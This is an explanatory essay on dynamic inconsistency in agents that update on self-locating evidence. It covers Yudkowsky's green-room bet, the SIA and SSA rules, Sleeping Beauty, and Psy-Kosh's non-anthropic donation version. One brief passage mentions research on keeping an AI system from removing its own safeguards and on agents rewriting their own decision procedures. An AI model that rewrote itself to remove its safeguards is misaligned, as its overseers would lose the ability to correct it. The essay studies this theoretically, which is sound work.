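# Dynamic inconsistency in agents that update on self-locating evidence

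## Copies, rooms and the probability of the coin

Self-locating evidence is information about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. A traveller who wakes in a hotel and reads "412" on the door may already have known that the hotel has a room 412, but she now learns that she is in it. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how such evidence should change an agent's credences, which are its degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published an argument against letting it change them at all. He imagined an agent that settles on a plan before an experimenter copies it. Once they see which room they are in and update on that, replacing their earlier credences with ones conditional on what they have learned, some of the copies want to break the plan, although they value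 the same things as before.

The standard illustration of self-locating belief comes from the philosopher John Perry, who in 1979 described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped walking only when he came to believe that he himself was making one. Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum, who discuss the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), report a general consensus that the usual Bayesian rules for updating need some amendment or supplement to cope with beliefs like this. Under conditionalization, the simplest of those rules, a proposition that becomes certain stays certain, which suits "the atomic number of lead is 82" but not "it is not yet noon". There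 is much less agreement on what the amendment should be.

### The green room

In Yudkowsky's case the uncertainty is about a coin, and there is no clock. An experimenter picks a binary digit of pi that you have never looked up, say the 256th, and counts 1 as heads and 0 as tails. This is called a logical coin because mathematics fixes the result. It is uncertain only because you don't know the digit, so you give each side a credence of 1/2. You go to sleep. If the coin is heads, the experimenter creates eighteen copies of you in green rooms and two in red rooms, and if it is tails, two in green rooms and eighteen in red. You knew all this in advance, every copy remembers it, and only the colour of the walls distinguishes the copies. You wake up in a green room. How confident should you be that the coin came up heads?

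On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways, in different branches, so all forty copies would exist. The logical coin avoids this complication because a digit of pi has the same value in every branch. Exactly twenty people wake up, and it is uncertain how many of them see green.

One answer uses the Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA: reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers you might be. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states it in roughly this form. "Might be" ranges over both results of the coin, and each possible observer carries the probability of the world he or she would live in. With your eyes still shut there are forty people you might be, twenty on heads and twenty on tails, each with a weight of 1/2. Seeing green leaves eighteen on heads and two on tails:

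P(heads | green) = (18 × 1/2) / (18 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2) = 9/10.

The main rival to SIA is the Self-Sampling Assumption, or SSA: reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom the rule tells you to count yourself. Take it to be all twenty copies. If the coin came up heads, 18/20 of the class see green, and if it came up tails, 2/20 do. Bayes' theorem then gives

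P(heads | green) = (1/2 × 18/20) / (1/2 × 18/20 + 1/2 × 2/20) = 9/10.

Both rules therefore put you at 90%.

In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom defends reasoning as if you had been drawn at random, even though nobody actually drew you. In his Dungeon case, the world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each; ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Most people Bostrom asked agreed that a prisoner who doesn't know the colour of their cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. How the prisoners got there makes no difference, and they may have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, without any lottery.

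Bostrom supports the figure with a betting argument. Suppose every prisoner has the same credence p of being in a blue cell, and so will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays a dollar if his own cell is blue. A hundred tickets cost 100p dollars and pay out 90 dollars in total. If p is above 0.9, a bookmaker can sell the prisoners their tickets, and if p is below 0.9, he can buy tickets from them. The prisoners are certain to lose money as a group in both cases, so only a credence of 0.9 protects them. Any one prisoner may still come out ahead.

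### Where the two rules come apart

Most of the well-known puzzles in this area are disputes between SIA and SSA, but the green room is not. Bostrom's Incubator is one such dispute. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it makes one room containing a man with a black beard. On heads it makes that room and a second one containing a man with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, so nobody can see his beard. Under SSA, a man in one of these rooms gives heads a probability of 1/2 while the lights are off. If the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black, he lowers it to 1/3, because everyone has a black beard on tails and only half do on heads. Under SIA he starts at 2/3, because two of the three men he might be are in the heads world, and seeing a black beard lowers this to 1/2.

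The rules differ here because the coin determines how many people exist. Bostrom states SIA as a separate principle that the bare fact of your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist, and he adds it to SSA. Armstrong's version combines the two. In the green room, twenty people exist whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the extra adjustment cancels and both rules give 90%.

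Changing the reference class looks more promising, because SSA leaves that choice partly open. Bostrom rules out rocks because a rock cannot bet or be wrong, and no one could be unsure whether he was the man or the rock. He leaves chimpanzees, Neanderthals and superintelligent computers as borderline cases. The choice affects the probability of heads in Incubator. If a rock replaces the white-bearded man, the man who knows he is in the black-bearded man's room should give heads a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

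Most such changes to the reference class make no difference in the green room. If the same thousand bystanders are added to the class on heads and on tails, the fractions who see green become 18/1020 and 2/1020, which is still a ratio of nine to one. Bostrom remarks that the problem of the reference class seems not to arise when the number of observers is the same on every hypothesis, and he is right for any class that includes all twenty copies.

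There is an exception, though, and it is the one that matters for the argument to come. The minimal reference class holds only those observers who have exactly your experience. Once you have seen green walls, it holds the copies who see green walls and nobody else. On heads it has eighteen members, all of whom see green. On tails it has two, and both of them see green. The fraction is 1 either way, so

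P(heads | green) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

On this way of counting, you have learned only that someone woke up in a green room, which was sure to happen however the coin fell. This way of counting is contested. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom says he thinks it unwise to adopt such a narrow class.

### Sleeping Beauty

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought to philosophers' attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days. If a fair coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking in between. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? David Lewis defended the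 answer 1/2 in 2001. The case for it is that she knew all along she would wake up, so she has learned nothing. Elga argues for 1/3. Beauty might be waking on Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If someone told her the coin had landed tails, she could not tell Monday from Tuesday, so the two tails situations deserve equal credence. If someone told her instead that it was Monday, the two Monday situations would deserve equal credence, because the coin is fair and the researchers could just as well toss it that evening. All three situations therefore deserve equal credence, and since the credences must sum to one, each is 1/3.

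SIA gives Elga's answer of 1/3, so people call its followers thirders. SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is Beauty's wakings in the experiment, but Bostrom shows that the answer depends on the reference class. In one version of the story, the answer is 2/5 if the class includes all her waking moments, even those before and after the experiment's uninformed mornings, and close to 1/3 if it also includes a great many outsiders.

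Halfers would be mistaken to carry their view of Beauty straight over to the green room, because Beauty was certain to have the experience she has, whereas you went to sleep not knowing whether you would see green or red. Elga concedes that Beauty gets no new information that rules out a possible world. On his account, her credence changes only because her place in time has become relevant to the coin. A halfer who keeps to 1/2 for Beauty because she has learned nothing needs further argument to give the same reason here, and the version of SSA that makes Beauty a halfer gives 90% in the green room. Beforehand, it was certain only that some copy would see green, and treating that as all your evidence requires something like the minimal reference class.

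Philosophers have not settled how to update in either case. *Decision Theory* (Elga, 2025), the syllabus for a graduate seminar at Princeton, still lists how to update self-locating probabilities among its discussion questions.

### Whether a copy may count the others' choices

To decide what to do, you need a rule for valuing actions as well as a credence in heads, and the presence of copies complicates both. Every copy in a green room has the same evidence and thinks in the same way, so each can be confident that the others will choose as it does. The rule must specify whether a copy may treat those matching choices as effects of its own choice.

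Causal decision theory (CDT) does not allow this. It values an act by its effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, and a copy alone in its room does not cause anyone else's decision. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by what the agent should expect on learning that they do it. If I learn that I said yes, I should expect that my copies did too, so EDT also counts the consequences of their answers. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes a follower of CDT as trying to improve the world and a follower of EDT as trying to get good news about it.

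Paul Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins to distinguish EDT from CDT. Two isolated people who think exactly alike must each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Under EDT, a player who cooperates should expect that the twin almost certainly does too, so cooperating is worth about 2 and defecting about 1. EDT therefore recommends cooperating. CDT assigns the twin's cooperation the same probability, q, whichever choice the player makes. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, so defecting is better by exactly 1 for any q. Weirich sides with CDT because cooperating here is only a sign of a good outcome and does nothing to produce one. Critics of CDT reply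 that twins who follow EDT receive more.

The choice of decision theory interacts with the choice between SIA and SSA. Armstrong points out that in the Sleeping Beauty problem, someone who combines EDT with SSA generally makes the same decisions as someone who combines CDT with SIA, so an onlooker could not work out Beauty's credence from her choices alone.

### Plans made before the toss

A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an action to each possible observation. In the rooms it has two entries, one for green and one for red. To judge a policy ex ante is to judge it before the toss and before anyone learns which room they are in, when heads and tails are still at 1/2 each. (A digit of pi never undergoes a toss, of course; "before the toss" means before the experimenter acts on the digit.)

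An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one plan beforehand and a different action when the time comes, though its values have not changed. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who decides on Tuesday that if he buys whisky in Wednesday's sale, he should not open it before the weekend, even if he feels tempted. On Wednesday he buys the whisky, feels tempted and drinks it. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are worth the money, but gives them up on finding out that they cause lung cancer, is not dynamically inconsistent, because he has learned a fact that his earlier judgment left out.

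The copy in the green room has learned something, as the smoker has, but the policy already specified what to do in a green room. Before going to sleep, you could work out what a copy would see there, what it would come to believe, and what you would want it to do. If the copy cares about the same things but wants to do something else, no new fact explains the difference, because the plan accounted for the green walls.

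An agent that is never copied, and whose acts matter only through what they cause, is normally dynamically consistent. The ex ante value of its policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation. Each term is the probability of making that observation multiplied by the expected value, given that observation, of the action the policy assigns to it. The best policy maximises every term. An agent that waits, updates and then picks the best action maximises the term for the observation it made, so it does what the best policy prescribed.

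An agent that doesn't act as it planned can lose money. Armstrong notes that if someone's preferences change predictably, others may be able to profit by selling him something now and trading it back later. An agent that foresees this has a motive to bind itself by leaving money in escrow, making a public promise or, if it has access to its own decision procedure, rewriting it. An agent that would, on reflection, want to replace its decision procedure is reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who arrives at 90% in the green room is such an agent, and the bet he offers the copies is meant to prove this.

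## The bet that the copies accept and their earlier self refuses

After reading the digit of pi and filling the rooms, Yudkowsky's experimenter offers every copy in a green room the same bet. He will give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red room, but only if all the copies in green rooms say yes. The copies in red rooms have no say, and if any copy in a green room refuses, nobody gains or loses anything.

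A dollar here stands for a fixed amount of whatever you value, so you can add and average the dollars, and ordinary caution about losing large sums doesn't come into it. Yudkowsky also supposes that you care about all your copies. The value of the bet is then the total over all twenty people:

heads: (18 × $1) − (2 × $3) = +$12

tails: (2 × $1) − (18 × $3) = −$52.

Before you go to sleep, heads and tails each have a credence of 1/2. The policy of saying yes in a green room is therefore worth

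(1/2 × $12) − (1/2 × $52) = −$20.

Refusing is worth nothing, which is better than losing $20, so you want your copies to refuse. Then one of them wakes up, sees green walls and raises its credence in heads to 90%. By its reckoning, saying yes is worth

(9/10 × $12) − (1/10 × $52) = +$5.60.

It says yes. All the other copies in green rooms reason the same way, so the bet goes ahead.

Both calculations use the same two totals, +$12 and −$52, and differ only in the weights. The copy will accept the bet only if its credence in heads is above 52/64, or about 81%. If its credence had stayed at 50%, it would have refused, as you wanted.

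The copies' 90% confidence in heads is accurate in an ordinary sense, even though they lose money by betting on it. Suppose the experimenter runs the experiment a hundred times, with a different digit each time, and gets fifty heads and fifty tails. In total, 1,000 copies wake up in green rooms (50 × 18 on heads and 50 × 2 on tails), and 900 of them are in a run where the coin came up heads. Nine in ten of the copies that say yes are therefore right about the coin. But the fifty winning bets bring in $600 and the fifty losing ones cost $2,600, for a net loss of $2,000, or $20 a run. Eighteen copies agree to each winning bet and only two agree to each losing one, but each run contains just one bet, however many copies agree to it.

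### Why Yudkowsky added paperclips

Yudkowsky at first suspected that the dollar bet involved counting the green copies twice. The bet pays more on heads because eighteen green copies each collect a dollar. Heads is also more probable to a copy that sees green, because it could be any of those eighteen. The reversal might therefore come only from counting them twice.

Selfishness could also explain the reversal. Suppose each copy cared only about its own money. A copy in a green room gets $1 from the bet however the coin landed, so it would accept at any credence, including 50%. Before the experiment, if you thought yourself equally likely to become any of the twenty copies, you would value the policy at −$20/20, or −$1, and want to refuse. This reversal happens because the copy in the green room no longer cares about the people in red rooms, any of whom you might have become, and not because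 of the update. Yudkowsky answers that an agent that cares about its own future would alter itself before the copying so that its copies cared about one another, since that gives it more pleasant experience to look forward to. A reader who finds this unconvincing could reject the dollar bet because selfishness might explain the reversal.

He therefore gives a second version with no money in it. A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and wants nothing else. The experimenter copies one into the rooms and offers the green-room copies a bet that creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If their answers differ, he destroys five. The policy of saying yes is worth

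(1/2 × 1) − (1/2 × 3) = −1 paperclip

before the experiment, and to a copy that has updated it is worth

(9/10 × 1) − (1/10 × 3) = +0.6 paperclips.

The reversal is still there. No copy has any welfare of its own at stake, and a paperclip is worth as much to the agent that goes to sleep as to every copy that wakes up, so neither selfishness nor altruism can be responsible. The suspected double counting has gone as well. On heads, the bet creates one paperclip whether eighteen copies agree to it or only one does, so the number of green copies affects the credence but not the prize. (Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the number should enter somewhere else, in the share of responsibility that each copy takes for the result.)

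### Which bets produce the reversal

The particular numbers don't matter much. Take any joint bet that wins w on heads and loses l on tails, where "joint" means that there is a single gain or loss however many copies agree to it. Before the toss, saying yes is worth (w − l)/2, so the earlier self accepts if

w > l.

To an updated copy, saying yes is worth (9w − l)/10, so the copy accepts if

9w > l.

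The earlier self refuses the bet and the copies accept it whenever the loss, l, is between w and 9w. The loss is 3w in the paperclip bet and 4⅓w in the dollar bet. If l is less than w, both accept, and if it is more than 9w, both refuse. A paperclip maximiser that stood to lose ten paperclips on tails would refuse the bet even after seeing green.

The nine is the number of green rooms on heads, eighteen, divided by the number on tails, two. A more lopsided arrangement widens the range. In *Forcing Anthropics* (2009), which Yudkowsky posted the day before he published the bet, a billion copies wake up in rooms of one colour and a single copy wakes up in a room of the other colour. Copies that saw the favourable colour would accept a joint bet there even if it could lose almost a billion times what it might win. With ten green rooms on heads and ten on tails, the range shrinks to nothing, because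 seeing green is then no evidence about the coin.

The copies can also refuse a bet that their earlier self wanted them to take. A bet that creates three paperclips on tails and destroys one on heads is worth +1 before the toss but −0.6 to an updated copy. Updating makes the agent give more weight to what happens on heads than it did when it made its plan, so it can make the agent either more or less willing to bet.

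### The premises

The arithmetic is undisputed, but Yudkowsky needs six premises to get from it to the conclusion that agents should not update on self-locating evidence. He states some of these premises and takes the others for granted.

1. The update: a copy that wakes up in a green room should raise its credence in heads from 1/2 to 9/10.
2. Shared goals: you and all your copies want the same things, and go on wanting them throughout.
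3. Linked answers: a copy may treat its own answer as settling what every copy in a green room answers.
4. Choice by expected value: a copy should give the answer with the higher expected value by the credences it has at the time.
5. Authority of the earlier view: if a copy's choice conflicts with the policy that was best ex ante, the copy is the one that has gone wrong.
6. From self-modification to belief: if an agent would rewrite itself so as not to update on a kind of evidence, it ought not to update on that evidence.

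Premises 1 to 4 are enough to produce the reversal. Adding premise 5 makes the reversal a criticism of the copy, and adding premise 6 makes it a criticism of the copy's credence in particular. Someone who wants to keep the update can therefore reject one of several other premises, and the four main responses differ in which one they reject.

One response is that the copies have nothing to update on. A copy that reasons with the minimal reference class keeps its credence in heads at 1/2 and refuses the bet, as its earlier self planned.

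None of the four main responses denies that the copies share their goals, which the paperclip version stipulates, but this premise restricts the argument to a certain kind of agent. The technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* shows that selfish and altruistic agents reach different decisions in problems of this sort. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 essay that rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion, objects that what you ought to believe about a coin shouldn't depend on how much you care about other people, so it is odd to choose an updating rule because of losses that only an altruist would suffer. This is a fair objection to anyone who would give altruists one credence and egoists another. Yudkowsky can reply that he needs only one example. An egoist and a paperclip maximiser in the same green room have the same evidence about the coin, so if 90% is the wrong credence for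 the paperclip maximiser, it is wrong for the egoist too.

The argument depends on the premise about linked answers more than it seems to. Under EDT, a copy needs no further assumption to treat the answers as linked. Yudkowsky also mentions "timeless" agents, which answer as if they controlled every decision process similar to their own. A copy that follows CDT has to work out on other grounds what the other copies will say, and then decide what difference its own answer would make. In the dollar bet, if it expects all the others to say yes, its own yes brings about a bet that it values at +$5.60. If it expects at least one of them to refuse, its answer makes no difference.

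Yudkowsky suggests penalising disagreement to help causal agents coordinate, so the experimenter destroys five paperclips if the answers differ. But the penalty helps them coordinate on refusing just as much as on accepting. A copy that expects the others to say yes gets +0.6 by saying yes and −5 by saying no. If it expects them to say no, it gets 0 by saying no and −5 by saying yes. A causal agent that remembers the plan and expects its copies to stick to it will therefore refuse, even with a credence of 90%. By the copies' updated estimates, they would all do better to say yes, and Yudkowsky assumes that competent agents will coordinate on the better of the two answers. He compares the problem to a game in which everyone wins $10 if all say yes, everyone loses $5 if all say no, and everyone loses $50 if the answers conflict. He thinks a causal agent that can win that game can presumably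 solve this problem too.

The effect of linking is easier to see if each copy in a green room has a separate bet, winning w on heads and losing l on tails. There are then eighteen wins on heads and two losses on tails, so the policy of accepting is worth (18w − 2l)/2, and the earlier self accepts if 9w > l. A copy that considers only its own bet accepts under the same condition, so the reversal disappears even though the copy has updated to 90%. If the copy instead treats its answer as settling all the others and adds up everyone's winnings, accepting is worth (9/10 × 18w) − (1/10 × 2l). It then accepts if 81w > l, and will again take bets that its earlier self would refuse. The response that keeps the update but counts one's own influence differently denies that a copy may credit its own answer with everything the group brings about.

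An updateless agent does not choose by expected value, at least in the form stated here. It follows the policy that is best by the ex ante probabilities. The copy may then believe that heads is 90% likely and still refuse the bet, because its credence no longer determines its answer. The 2024 essay rejects this way of choosing but agrees that an agent who adopts it will act the same way whatever rule it uses to update its beliefs.

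The remaining response denies that the earlier view has authority. People who take this line keep the update, accept the bet and don't mind that their earlier selves would have objected. The reason for siding with the earlier self is that its plan already allowed for the green walls. On this view, according to a commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, learning means reacting to news the way your past self would have wanted. The reason for siding with the copy is that only the copy has seen the walls. As the 2024 essay puts it, someone who must decide now and has made no commitment has no reason to decide as if the coin's two results were still equally likely.

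This is hard to settle from ordinary experience, because an agent that is never copied normally has no conflict between its plan and its present judgement. A copy in a green room has to choose between the two, and its past success in following them when they agreed doesn't show which to drop.

### From self-modification to belief

Before the experiment, an agent that updates on self-locating evidence can predict that its copies will accept the bet, and it expects to lose $20 as a result. It would pay up to $20 to stop them. If it can rewrite its own decision procedure, it can stop them without paying. Yudkowsky infers from this that agents that update on self-locating evidence will modify themselves to stop doing so. He offers the paperclip version as evidence that this is true of agents in general, whatever they start out caring about.

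Later work has treated the general question more formally. *Understanding Trust*, a paper on how to keep an AI system from removing its own safeguards, studies which properties of an agent persist when the agent can change itself. It describes properties that persist in this way as "tiling". In those terms, Yudkowsky is claiming that updating on self-locating evidence doesn't tile.

But the agent wants its copies to refuse the bet, and changing their credences is only one way to get that. It could make a binding commitment to refuse this particular bet. The 2024 essay points out that an agent that updates has every reason to do this beforehand if it can, because at that point it has seen nothing and agrees that the bet is bad. The agent could also adopt updateless choice, which would keep its copies to the plan whatever they believed. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*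 describes an agent that expects its future self to act against its present wishes but doesn't want to fix a policy yet, because the future self will be better at working out what to do. The commenter advises such an agent to make itself updateless and drop any goals that refer to itself in particular. This changes how the agent chooses and what it cares about, without requiring any particular credence in heads.

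Still, there is a case for 50%. Any credence below 75% would make the copies refuse the paperclip bet, but any credence other than 50% would still produce a reversal on some other bet. A copy with credence p in heads accepts a joint bet if pw > (1 − p)l, and this agrees with the earlier self's condition, w > l, for every possible w and l only if p is 1/2. So if the agent must choose by expected value and treat its copies' answers as linked, 50% is the only credence that removes every reversal. Yudkowsky's inference is therefore a good one for an agent that has already ruled out changing anything else.

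Having a reason to want a belief is different from having evidence that it is true. A climber who has to jump across a gap may have good reason to want to be certain she will make it, because she may jump better if she is, but her certainty doesn't make the gap narrower. Similarly, the earlier self may have good reason to want copies that give heads a credence of 50%, while a copy that sees green walls has good evidence that heads is more likely. Yudkowsky does not offer a separate argument to get from a reason to want a belief to evidence that it is true.

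One exchange shows why Yudkowsky finds the step natural. When he explained the problem to someone, they replied that nobody wants to build a conscious AI, so of course nobody would want an AI to reason from its own existence as an observer. Yudkowsky answered that when a problem is this confusing, and you want to build a machine that avoids a certain kind of reasoning, perhaps the correct solution avoids it too. That is a reasonable hunch about where to look for the solution, but it doesn't show that the copies have the wrong credence. An updateless machine that kept the 90% credence would also fit what the designer wants.

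### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky says he generally finds it compelling when someone shows that a way of deciding is reflectively inconsistent, but he was uneasy about where this argument led. Most of *Forcing Anthropics* explains why he couldn't do without anthropic updates, though it ends with a promise to argue the next day that they "must be illegal" and that the right answer was 50%. If he ignored how common his experiences were among observers, he could see no good reason to deny being a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed briefly by chance movements of particles. He admitted he was confused about what makes an observer real, or one observer rather than another, and said he would prefer an answer that didn't use such notions, but he didn't have one.

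He published the bet without having resolved the difficulty. In the same piece, he wrote that he would not want to build an AI that believed it was a Boltzmann brain either, and he asked whether some form of inference could reject that conclusion without reasoning about subjectivity. He also reported Bostrom's idea of dividing responsibility for the result. He disliked the idea at first but didn't dismiss it, since he was no happier with the alternative.

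He has continued to use self-locating evidence. In *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* (2026), he treats the orderliness of our experience as "overwhelming anthropic evidence" against theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, and he rejects the reply that one might simply not believe in anthropic reasoning. He doesn't discuss the green rooms again there. His later position is hard to reconcile with giving up such evidence altogether, but it is compatible with a narrower lesson about how copies should choose.

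In the most damaging note he added to the 2009 argument, he reported that a reader had rebuilt the problem with ordinary people and no copying. The inconsistency in the green room may therefore have little to do with self-locating evidence.

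## The same reversal among ten people without copying

A commenter called Psy-Kosh rebuilt the problem so that it needs only people and marbles. Twenty rational people meet and agree on a strategy. An experimenter then uses a logical coin to choose between two buckets, one holding eighteen green marbles and two red, the other two green and eighteen red. Each person takes a marble without looking and keeps it, which empties the bucket. From then on, nobody can talk to the others or see their marbles. The experimenter offers Yudkowsky's bet, with marbles in place of rooms, to everyone who drew green, and the bet goes ahead only if they all accept.

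The numbers are the same as in the version with copying. Accepting is worth −$20 to the group before the draw, and +$5.60 to someone who has drawn green and become 90% confident that the bucket is the mostly green one. But all twenty people existed before the draw, and they all know who and where they are. Yudkowsky first took Psy-Kosh to mean that only one person would draw a marble, in which case no reversal occurs. After Psy-Kosh explained that all twenty draw, Yudkowsky agreed that the two problems looked equivalent and that anyone holding a green marble should be 90% confident.

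### Ten people and a donation

A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, uses a simpler version. Ten people want to raise as much money as they can for a charity. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a coin. On heads he picks one of them at random to be a decider, and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

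Suppose the ten agree on a policy beforehand. Saying yea is worth

(1/2 × $100) + (1/2 × $1,000) = $550,

and saying nay is worth $700, so they should agree to say nay. Then one of them learns that she is a decider. That was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so she raises her credence in tails to 90%. By her reckoning, a unanimous yea is now worth

(1/10 × $100) + (9/10 × $1,000) = $910.

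She wants to say yea, and so does every other decider. If they all reason this way, the group raises $550 on average when it could have raised $700.

The person who posed the problem in the thread gave no credit for replying that consistency requires the first answer. Anyone who answers "nay" also has to find the error in the second calculation, but that calculation contains no error.

### The update is ordinary conditioning

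Each of the ten has a 1/10 chance of being a decider on heads and a 9/10 chance on tails. Before the toss, each person's probability of becoming one is therefore

(1/2 × 1/10) + (1/2 × 9/10) = 1/2,

and Bayes' theorem gives

P(tails | decider) = (1/2 × 9/10) / (1/2) = 9/10

P(tails | not a decider) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2) = 1/10.

Nothing in this case depends on SIA, SSA or a reference class. For each person, "I will be a decider" was an open question with a definite probability beforehand, just as "I will test positive" is for a patient waiting for a result. Someone who answers 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem can therefore consistently accept the 90%.

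The update also passes a test that some self-locating updates fail. Before the toss, each person expects to end up with an average credence in tails of

(1/2 × 9/10) + (1/2 × 1/10) = 1/2,

which is the credence they already have. Conditioning always works like this. If you could predict that the evidence would raise your credence, you should have raised it already. The usual name for this property is conservation of expected evidence, and *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* points out that SIA can violate it: an agent may know for certain which way its probability is going to move. A thirder in the Sleeping Beauty problem knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 when she wakes, although it is 1/2 now. If a reversal arose only in cases like hers, one might suspect the update. The ten people's credences show no such drift, and they still want to abandon their plan.

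### Two halves of one average

The $910 is the value of the yea policy given that you are a decider. The same policy also has a value given that you are not one, since other people will then be carrying it out:

(1/10 × $1,000) + (9/10 × $100) = $190.

Each person is equally likely to be a decider or not, so the policy's value beforehand is the average of the two figures.

| Policy | If you are a decider | If you are not | Average |
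|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $910 | $190 | $550 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |

So the planner and the decider agree on every expectation. Compared with nay, yea has an expected payoff $210 higher if you are a decider and $510 lower if you are not. The planner averages over both cases, while the decider considers only the first.

Yudkowsky's bet divides in the same way. Seen from a green room it is worth +$5.60. Seen from a red room, where heads has a probability of only 1/10, it is worth

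(1/10 × $12) − (9/10 × $52) = −$45.60.

The bet is worth an average of +$5.60 to copies in green rooms and −$45.60 to copies in red rooms. Over many runs, half the copies wake up in each color, so the overall average is −$20. Copies in red rooms, whom nobody asks about the bet, have a much stronger reason to refuse it than copies in green rooms have to accept it.

### Why the plan and the later choice come apart

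An agent that is never copied normally keeps to its best plan, because the plan's value is a sum with a separate term for each observation. The terms are separate because, in a one-person problem with perfect memory, what you would do on seeing green matters only if you do see green. (Memory matters because someone who forgets may face the same observation twice, in which case a single entry in the policy acts on both occasions.)

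Among the ten people, the policy "say yea if you are a decider" affects both terms, because when you are not a decider, somebody else is and follows it. Changing the entry from nay to yea raises the term for "decider" by 1/2 × $210, or $105, and lowers the term for "not a decider" by 1/2 × $510, or $255. A decider who maximises only the term for what she has observed counts the $105 gain and ignores the $255 loss.

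One commenter in the thread proposed a variation that isolates this cause. Give each decider a rock, and let a single outsider make the decision for everyone after opening one of the ten doors at random. If she sees a rock, her credence in tails rises to 90% and she says yea, which is worth $910. If she sees no rock, she says nay and gets $700, where yea would have been worth only $190. Before she opens the door, this policy is worth

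(1/2 × $910) + (1/2 × $700) = $805,

which is better than always saying nay, so her plan and her later choice agree. She has the same evidence as a decider and arrives at the same credence. But nobody says yea on her behalf when she opens a door and finds no rock.

It is easier to see what the group loses in a case with only two people. One of two marbles is green, and the other is green if a fair coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. Each person draws one, and whoever holds green decides on a joint bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $3 on tails. Before the draw, the bet is worth −50 cents. A person who draws green should put the probability of heads at 2/3, which makes the bet worth about +33 cents. This reasoning is correct, but only a person who draws red can know for certain how the coin landed. That person knows that it landed tails and that the bet will lose, but has no vote.

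Radford Neal's *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023) works through Yudkowsky's bet with twenty people and urns. In the discussion below the essay, Neal fixes everyone else's answer at yes and considers what one person should plan to say on drawing a green ball. Planning to say yes is worth −$20 to the group, and planning to say no is worth −$22.80. Saying no is worse because it has an effect only when that person draws green, which is nine times as likely when the bet would win as when it would lose. The $2.80 difference is half the $5.60 that the person calculates after drawing green, because the chance of drawing green is a half. One person's plan therefore agrees with their later choice if everyone else's answer is fixed, and the conflict appears only when the planner sets everybody's answer at once.

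Some one-person problems are exceptions, but for a different reason. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the principle that each act in the best plan is still the best act once you have performed the earlier ones. He finds it highly implausible for followers of CDT in problems modelled on Newcomb's, where, unlike in the donation problem, someone has already predicted what you will do. In such problems, a plan may have the highest expected value only as long as you believe that you won't choose it.

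### What the commenters blamed

Several people in the thread objected to the $1,000 in the decider's calculation, because the charity gets that sum only if eight other people also say yea. They are right, and a decider who is sure that everyone else will stick to the plan should value her own yea at 1/10 × $100, or $10, and her nay at $700. But the objection applies to treating the answers as linked, not to the arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the link still gets $910. Working out what to expect of the others without assuming a link requires an equilibrium analysis.

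Another contributor pointed out that nine of the ten people will guess the coin correctly, but that there is an even chance that the one who guesses wrongly is in charge. On heads, the sole decider is 90% confident of tails and wrong, and on tails all nine deciders are right, so the people in charge are right in only half the rounds. The contributor concluded that the $910 must be false, but that doesn't follow. In a hundred rounds, fifty of each kind, the organiser appoints 500 deciders, 450 of them in tails rounds. If they all say yea, the average donation is $550 when each round is counted once, and $910 when each round is counted once for every decider in it.

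One person argued for committing to yea because a commitment to nay is worth only $350, a half chance of being a decider times $700. But the charity also gets $700 from the nay policy when you are not a decider. Counting only the cases where you are a decider makes yea worth $455 and nay $350, which are half the values a decider compares. The other cases add $95 to yea and $350 to nay, for totals of $550 and $700.

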